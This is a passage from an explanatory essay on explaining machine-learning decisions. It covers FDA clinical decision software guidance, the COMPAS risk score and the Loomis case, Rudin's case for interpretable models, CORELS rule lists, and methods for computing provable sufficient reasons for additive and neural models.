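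But an average over a test set doesn't show which patients the model will get wrong, and it is a poor measure of accuracy for groups that were rare in the test. An explanation can help a developer here. If many reasons include pixels outside the lungs, the developer has grounds to suspect that the model will fail at a hospital where the X-ray borders look different, and can look for test data from such a hospital.

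### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for information that is closer to test results than to proofs. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 29, describes how the agency interprets the criteria.

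Software that analyzes a scan can't qualify for the exemption, because it is a device under the law however good its explanations are. Whether a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations therefore matters mainly for software that works from records, such as diagnoses, symptoms and single laboratory results.

For that software, even if it is complex or proprietary, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation studies. The account should let clinicians judge whether the data resemble their own patients, and should identify groups for which the software's accuracy is untested or varies widely. The agency also wants clinicians to see relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values, and considers it helpful to show how the software applied its logic to that patient. A sufficient reason could do this by listing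 the values that guaranteed the recommendation. It would not replace the information about data and validation, and the guidance does not require a proof.

The FDA does not think a clinician can review the basis of an urgent recommendation. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which grows under time pressure. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules for a program that predicts heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if the prediction were for the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

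### A risk score with a secret formula

A hospital that buys a model can demand test results and inspect its predictions, but defendants in US courts have less power over the models that assess them. The best-known of these models is COMPAS, which predicts whether someone will commit another crime. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS uses 137 questions, such as how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and produces scores from 1 to 10, with 8 and above labeled "high". Its developer, Northpointe, now called Equivant, treats the formula as a trade secret.

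Eric Loomis challenged that secrecy. Wisconsin prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and using a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check a score's accuracy without knowing how the company calculated it.

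In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It accepted that he could not examine how COMPAS weighed his answers. But the report attached to his case listed 21 questions with the answers, including 12 previous arrests, so he could check the answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong.

Loomis could check the input x but not the model f. If the record wrongly listed 12 arrests instead of 2, he could correct it. But he could not find out whether 2 arrests would have lowered his score (a question about contrastive reasons) or whether his arrests alone were enough for a high score (a question about sufficient reasons).

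The secrecy left open whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. Loomis argued that it did. The state replied that COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. An expert with access to the model could have tested this simply by changing the answer for sex and looking at the score. The court instead ruled that using gender was acceptable either way, because it made the predictions more accurate.

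The court did limit the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely remain in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must warn that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. The trial judge had said Loomis would have received the same sentence without the scores.

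An explanation might be more useful to a judge than these general warnings. The court cited a statement by Wisconsin's corrections department that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even without any violent offense. A judge who saw those four facts listed as the sufficient reason for a high score would know that the score did not reflect any past violence. Nobody appears to have tested whether judges would then sentence differently, and the medical experiments are a reason not to assume they would.

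The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling stood (Wikipedia, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). *Algorithmic fairness*, a paper from August 2025, describes judges and parole boards as increasingly reliant on risk scores over the past decade. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, a review from November 2025, describes COMPAS as still in use in the United States.

### What outsiders can learn without the model

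In 2016, the news organization ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been misclassified as higher risk. White defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black ones to have been misclassified as low risk. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, disputed the analysis. The journalists needed only scores and outcomes, which can show how often a model is wrong about each group but not why it gave anyone a particular score.

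Dressel and Farid tested the accuracy of COMPAS in 2018. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) describes how they recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants predicted reoffending with 62 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. They also found that a simple linear model using only age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

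Equal accuracy doesn't show that COMPAS itself relies mainly on age and convictions. Two models that are each wrong about 35 percent of people could be wrong about entirely different people, and would then disagree about 70 percent of all the people they assess.

An analyst can do better by training a model to imitate the scores themselves instead of predicting crimes. But an imitation that matches nearly every score can still give the wrong reasons, as the simplified version of the small lender's rule did for applicant A. Imagine a secret tool that rates people as high risk if they have at least five previous arrests, and ignores everything else. An analyst has no data on the number of arrests and builds an imitation that rates people as high risk if their first arrest came before they turned 18. Among 1,000 defendants, the two facts usually go together:

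| | First arrest before 18 | First arrest at 18 or later |
|---|---|---|
| At least five arrests | 380 | 20 |
| Fewer than five arrests | 20 | 580 |

The imitation agrees with the secret tool on 960 of the 1,000 people. For the 380 people whom both rate as high risk, a verifier can prove that an early first arrest is a sufficient reason for the imitation's rating. The proof is correct, but the secret tool does not use that fact. The explanation is therefore wrong about the secret tool for all 380 people, even though the two ratings match.

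Adding the missing feature might not solve the problem. If everyone with five arrests had also had an early first arrest, and nobody else had, both rules would fit the data perfectly. To tell the rules apart, the analyst would have to invent a defendant with many arrests and a late first one, then run the secret tool on that person's answers.

Each further level of access allows stronger claims:

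| What outsiders have | What they can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and later crimes | Error rates for each group | Why anyone received a particular score |
| Past defendants' answers and scores | How well an imitation model matches the scores | Whether the imitation relies on the same facts |
| Permission to run the tool on invented answers | That a certain change alters a score, and how often certain facts lead to a high score | Whether rare exceptions exist |
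| The model itself | That certain facts guarantee a score | Whether the score is a good prediction |

Running the tool on invented answers would have answered some of Loomis's questions. One run that lowers the score proves a contrastive reason, and one exception refutes a claim of sufficiency. The 738 runs discussed earlier would be enough to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how often his arrests lead to a high score. To prove that they always do, an outsider would have to try every combination of the other answers. For 21 yes-or-no questions there are about 2.1 million combinations, which a computer could try if the company allowed it, but for 137 there are more than 10⁴¹, which is too many to try. A verifier can prove the claim without trying every combination, but it needs the tool's formula.

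A court could keep a model secret from the public but give it in confidence to an independent expert, much as the EU ruling on credit assessments provides for disputed trade secrets. The expert could then compute a defendant's sufficient and contrastive reasons and report them without publishing the model's weights. The defendant would still have to trust the expert, whereas anyone can read and check a short published list of rules.

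## Would a simpler model remove the problem?

Courts, hospitals and lenders would have less need for proofs if they used models that people could read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should use such models for high-stakes decisions, for two reasons. The first is that explanations added afterwards to a black box, a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow, are not faithful to what it computes. The second is that an interpretable model, whose form a person can follow, is often just as accurate.

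Rudin also suggests a law banning black boxes from certain decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

### Are added explanations always unfaithful?

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the original, and she writes that explanations "must be wrong." If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even a close imitation may rely on different facts, for example on race when the original uses only age and criminal record.

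This is a good argument against imitations, and the tests that refuted most anchors on several datasets extend it to other heuristics. It does not apply to a proved sufficient reason, which does not imitate the model and is faithful by construction within its perturbation domain. Inadequate income and a poor payment history were enough for the small lender to refuse applicant A. That statement is true even though it leaves out how the lender treats everyone else.

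Some of Rudin's other objections apply to proofs as well. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge may not know this. Anyone who read a published formula would notice the omission, but a sufficient reason for one defendant's score would not reveal it, because a factor missing from that reason may still affect other people's scores.

Long questionnaires also make errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, and if 1 percent of them contain typing errors, about 73 percent of defendants will have at least one error in their record. With three answers, the figure would be 3 percent. A proof starts from the recorded answers, so it can't detect these errors.

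Explanation software can go wrong too. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes an error found during development, when the obvious way to read LIME's output reversed the direction of every effect. An automatic test now checks for this error.

### What does a simple model cost in accuracy?

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. The best-known evidence comes from CORELS, an algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran on the Florida records from the COMPAS dispute. It produced this complete model:

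1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict reoffending within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

> share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

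With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least half a percent of the cases. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it computes the lowest total that any continuation could reach. If that total is no lower than that of the best complete list so far, it discards every continuation at once. When no unfinished lists remain, the best complete list found is provably optimal.

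The proof covers only the training data and lists made from a fixed set of about 120 conditions. It does not cover accuracy on new defendants, which Angelino and colleagues measured separately by splitting 6,907 records in ten ways. The rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 percent. Random forests, logistic regression and six other methods did not differ significantly from them. A list that used only age and prior offenses also did about as well as COMPAS. But like COMPAS, the simple lists wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

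All these methods were wrong about a third of the time. Perhaps little in the records besides age and criminal history helps predict reoffending, in which case a more complex model could not do much better. Their similar accuracy is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weak evidence that simple models would match complex ones on tasks with more complicated patterns.

Rudin offers a more general reason to expect ties. If many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. Rudin presents this as a theory that still needs support. Having many such models also means that a small change in the data can produce a different model, and therefore different reasons for its decisions. In seven of the ten splits, CORELS found a list like the one above, except that the second rule covered only people aged 21 or 22. In the other three, it added a separate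 rule for people aged 23 to 25.

Results on credit data are similar. In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a contest using applications for home-equity credit, and asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group instead entered an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each part of the record, and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on these data. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an even simpler entry, with two rules of three conditions each. It was right 72 percent of the time, while the best model of any kind reached about 74 percent. Across the roughly 10,500 applications in the dataset, that difference is about 200 extra mistakes, which might matter to a lender.

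The group's own paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), leaves open whether a black box is also unnecessary for other financial data. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) returns to the FICO data and suggests that interpretable models may lose no accuracy if people design them "flexibly and carefully", so matching a black box's accuracy can take skilled work.

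Newer comparisons often use the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model made of boosted trees. A user can plot its curve for each feature to see how much each value adds to the score. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares EBMs with tree ensembles and compact rule models on 40 datasets. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares EBMs with several black boxes, including TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

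| Data | Interpretable model | AUC | Black box | AUC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 datasets | EBM | 0.919 | LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.917 | +0.1 |
| 40 datasets | Least accurate compact rule model | 0.905 | LightGBM | 0.917 | −1.3 |
| Cardiovascular screening | EBM | 0.843 | TabICL | 0.844 | −0.1 |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | Additive model with smooth curves | 0.900 | Most accurate black box | 0.917 | −1.7 |

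The EBM's small lead in the first row comes from 16 synthetic datasets. The published averages imply that it was about 0.1 points behind LightGBM on the 24 real ones. The EBM scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

The last row is the clearest recent case against Rudin's second premise on tabular data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns explanations back into predictors and measures how much accuracy they lose. The loss was small, so the paper concludes that a black box with added explanations can keep its accuracy and still show most of what the additive model would have shown. But even when the average loss is small, the explanation given to a particular person can be wrong, which was Rudin's original complaint.

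For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains and proposes changing the network instead of replacing it. In one design, the network compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. These networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. The comparisons are faithful explanations because they are part of the computation. However, ordinary network layers still determine what counts as similar, so a user can see which head the network matched without knowing why it rated the two heads as similar.

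Open-ended text is harder still, because nobody can write a short list of rules that answers questions or summarizes a medical record as well as a language model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that interpretable models cannot solve many real problems. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. If a network finds more cancers than any interpretable model, Rudin's conclusion would require some patients to accept worse care in return for a clearer explanation.

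The proposed ban would not affect such a network, since it applies only when an interpretable model is equally good. It would mainly affect credit scoring and the prediction of reoffending, where the evidence for equal accuracy is strongest. The COMPAS model may already be simple enough to interpret. Rudin notes that its documentation describes a model that people could understand if the company published it.

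### A readable model can still be hard to explain

The small lender's rule fits on one line, but applicant B's refusal has four minimal sufficient reasons. Even if the lender published the rule, it would still have to decide which of them to give B.

The reason a person reads off a model may also be longer than necessary. The first rule in the CORELS list applies to a 19-year-old man with five prior offenses, so his age and sex seem to explain the prediction. But his five offenses alone are enough, because the third rule would apply at any other age. For a 40-year-old woman with no prior offenses, none of the three rules applies, and a reader would probably cite her age, sex and record. Her record and either her age or her sex are enough.

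*No silver bullet* argues that reasons found by inspecting interpretable models can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary features. It proposes computing rigorous reasons for these models too, which is fast for decision trees and rule lists if the reasons only need to be subset-minimal. Finding a smallest reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

Additive models look easier, because each feature contributes separately:

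> score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

A program can find a smallest sufficient reason much as it does for a perceptron, by fixing the features that could move the score furthest toward the opposite decision. To identify them, it needs the lowest or highest point of each curve fᵢ. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty of finding this point depends on the curve and the type of input. The program can try every value if a feature has only a few, or use calculus if the curve is a spline, which consists of smooth polynomial pieces.

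If a neural network with a continuous input produces the curve, finding the lowest point can be as hard as working out whether any set of yes-or-no answers satisfies a logical formula. A single number can encode many such answers in its binary digits. A network can extract those digits and test the answers against the formula, so we can tell from its lowest output whether any set of answers satisfies it.

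The table summarizes their results for features that vary independently. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless NP-hard problems have one.

| Task | A few values per feature, any curve | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Find a smallest contrastive reason | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
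| Compute Shapley values of the score | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Compute Shapley values of the decision | hard | hard | hard |
| Check whether a feature can ever affect a decision | hard | polynomial | hard |

A feature can appear in a published formula without ever affecting a decision, so the last row is less surprising than it may seem. Suppose a lender approves applicants when 4I + 2H + 2D + L ≥ 4. Long employment (L) earns a point, but the other features always add up to an even number. That point can raise a total from 2 to 3 but never from 3 to 4, so employment never affects a decision. This is easy to spot with four features, but with many features and irregular weights it can require searching through an enormous number of totals.

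Bassan and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid some of the hard cases. One is to sort continuous values into bins, such as income bands, as many additive models already do. This moves a model into the first column. The other is to round the weights, which makes Shapley values of the decision manageable to compute when each feature has only a few values. If 40 yes-or-no questions are worth at most 3 whole points each, there are more than a trillion possible applicants but at most 121 different totals. A program can count the applicants at each total by adding one question at a time.

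### Designing models for cheap explanations

A developer can also keep some of a neural network's flexibility while choosing a structure that reduces the computation needed for proofs. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* gives a method for finding a smallest sufficient reason for such a model within a distance ε of the input.

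Suppose an applicant's score is 5 points above the threshold, and changes within ε to five features could lower it by at most 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1 points. The last three can vary, because together they can remove only 4 points, so fixing the first two is enough. Fixing any single feature is not enough, because even with the first fixed, the other four could remove 8 points.

In practice, a verifier computes a range for each feature's largest effect and narrows the ranges until it can rank the features. It can do this for many features at once, and each query involves only one small network. Binary search then finds how many features to fix, using about five queries on the full model for the 23 features in the FICO data.

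The researchers compared this method with the deletion algorithm, run on the same models with the features ranked by sensitivity:

| Data | Features | Smallest reason: size | Smallest reason: time | Deletion: size | Deletion: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| Credit | 20 | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| FICO | 23 | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

Although the new method solves a harder problem, it was 3 to 18 times as fast on two of the datasets. It was slower on FICO. The breast cancer results use ε = 0.01 on rescaled inputs, while the other two use 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the average breast cancer reason grew to 9.8 features and took 146 seconds to compute.

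These reasons are proved, but people usually interpret additive models by plotting each curve from sampled points. The researchers also tested this approach by replacing every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. It took 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31 percent of the resulting reasons on the credit data and 25 percent on FICO. A reason that leaves no margin for error fails if a curve dips between two sampled points. Someone who trusts the plots could therefore draw a false conclusion from a model that looks fully transparent.

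The structure may reduce accuracy somewhat. The neural additive model classified 69 percent of FICO cases correctly, compared with 72 percent for the two-rule model and about 74 percent for the best model reported in *AI Explainability 360*. The tests may have split the data differently, so the true gap between the neural additive model and the best model could be smaller or larger than five points.

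Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train a network to produce a reason along with each prediction. The network scores every feature from 0 to 1, and those scoring at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, the program keeps those features, changes the others, and runs the network again. It then adjusts the network to reduce the sum of three penalties: for a wrong prediction, for a different prediction on the second run, and for a long reason. Training therefore changes the model until short reasons are enough to preserve its predictions, whereas a verifier has to find reasons for the model as it is.

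For images, the program changed the other pixels with an adversarial attack, which searches for changes within ε = 0.12 that are likely to reverse the prediction. For text, it could replace the other words at random. The table shows how often the prediction stayed the same in testing when the pixels or words outside the reason were changed in the same way. IMDB contains film reviews, and SNLI contains pairs of sentences for judging whether one follows from the other.

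| Data | Change in accuracy (points) | Share of input in the reason | Reasons that survived | Time per reason | Time for Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | +0.15 | 1.4% | 99.3% | 0.000001 s | 0.11 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | −1.96 | 13.0% | 90.4% | 0.00001 s | 0.8 s |
| ImageNet photographs | −4.7 | 0.5% | 80.9% | 0.0001 s | 119 s |
| IMDB | −0.87 | 49.7% | 95.7% | 0.001 s | 22 s |
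| SNLI | −0.61 | 53.7% | 95.4% | 0.001 s | 95 s |

Producing the reasons takes almost no extra computation once training is over, but training takes at least twice as much as usual, and more when it includes attacks. The developer can give less weight to the penalties for long or unreliable reasons, which protects accuracy but makes the explanations worse.

None of these reasons is proved, because surviving an attack means only that one search found no counterexample. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded against about one reason in five. Anchors did better on ImageNet, where 88.9 percent of its reasons survived on an ordinary network, but its reasons covered 20 percent of the image.

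A developer could send each proposed reason to a verifier. Checking one proposed set of pixels takes a single query, whereas explaining an MNIST digit by deletion takes 784. If the verifier succeeded, it would prove that the reason is sufficient, but not that it is minimal. This could work for networks about as large as those verifiers already handle, but probably not for the much larger network that Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained on ImageNet.
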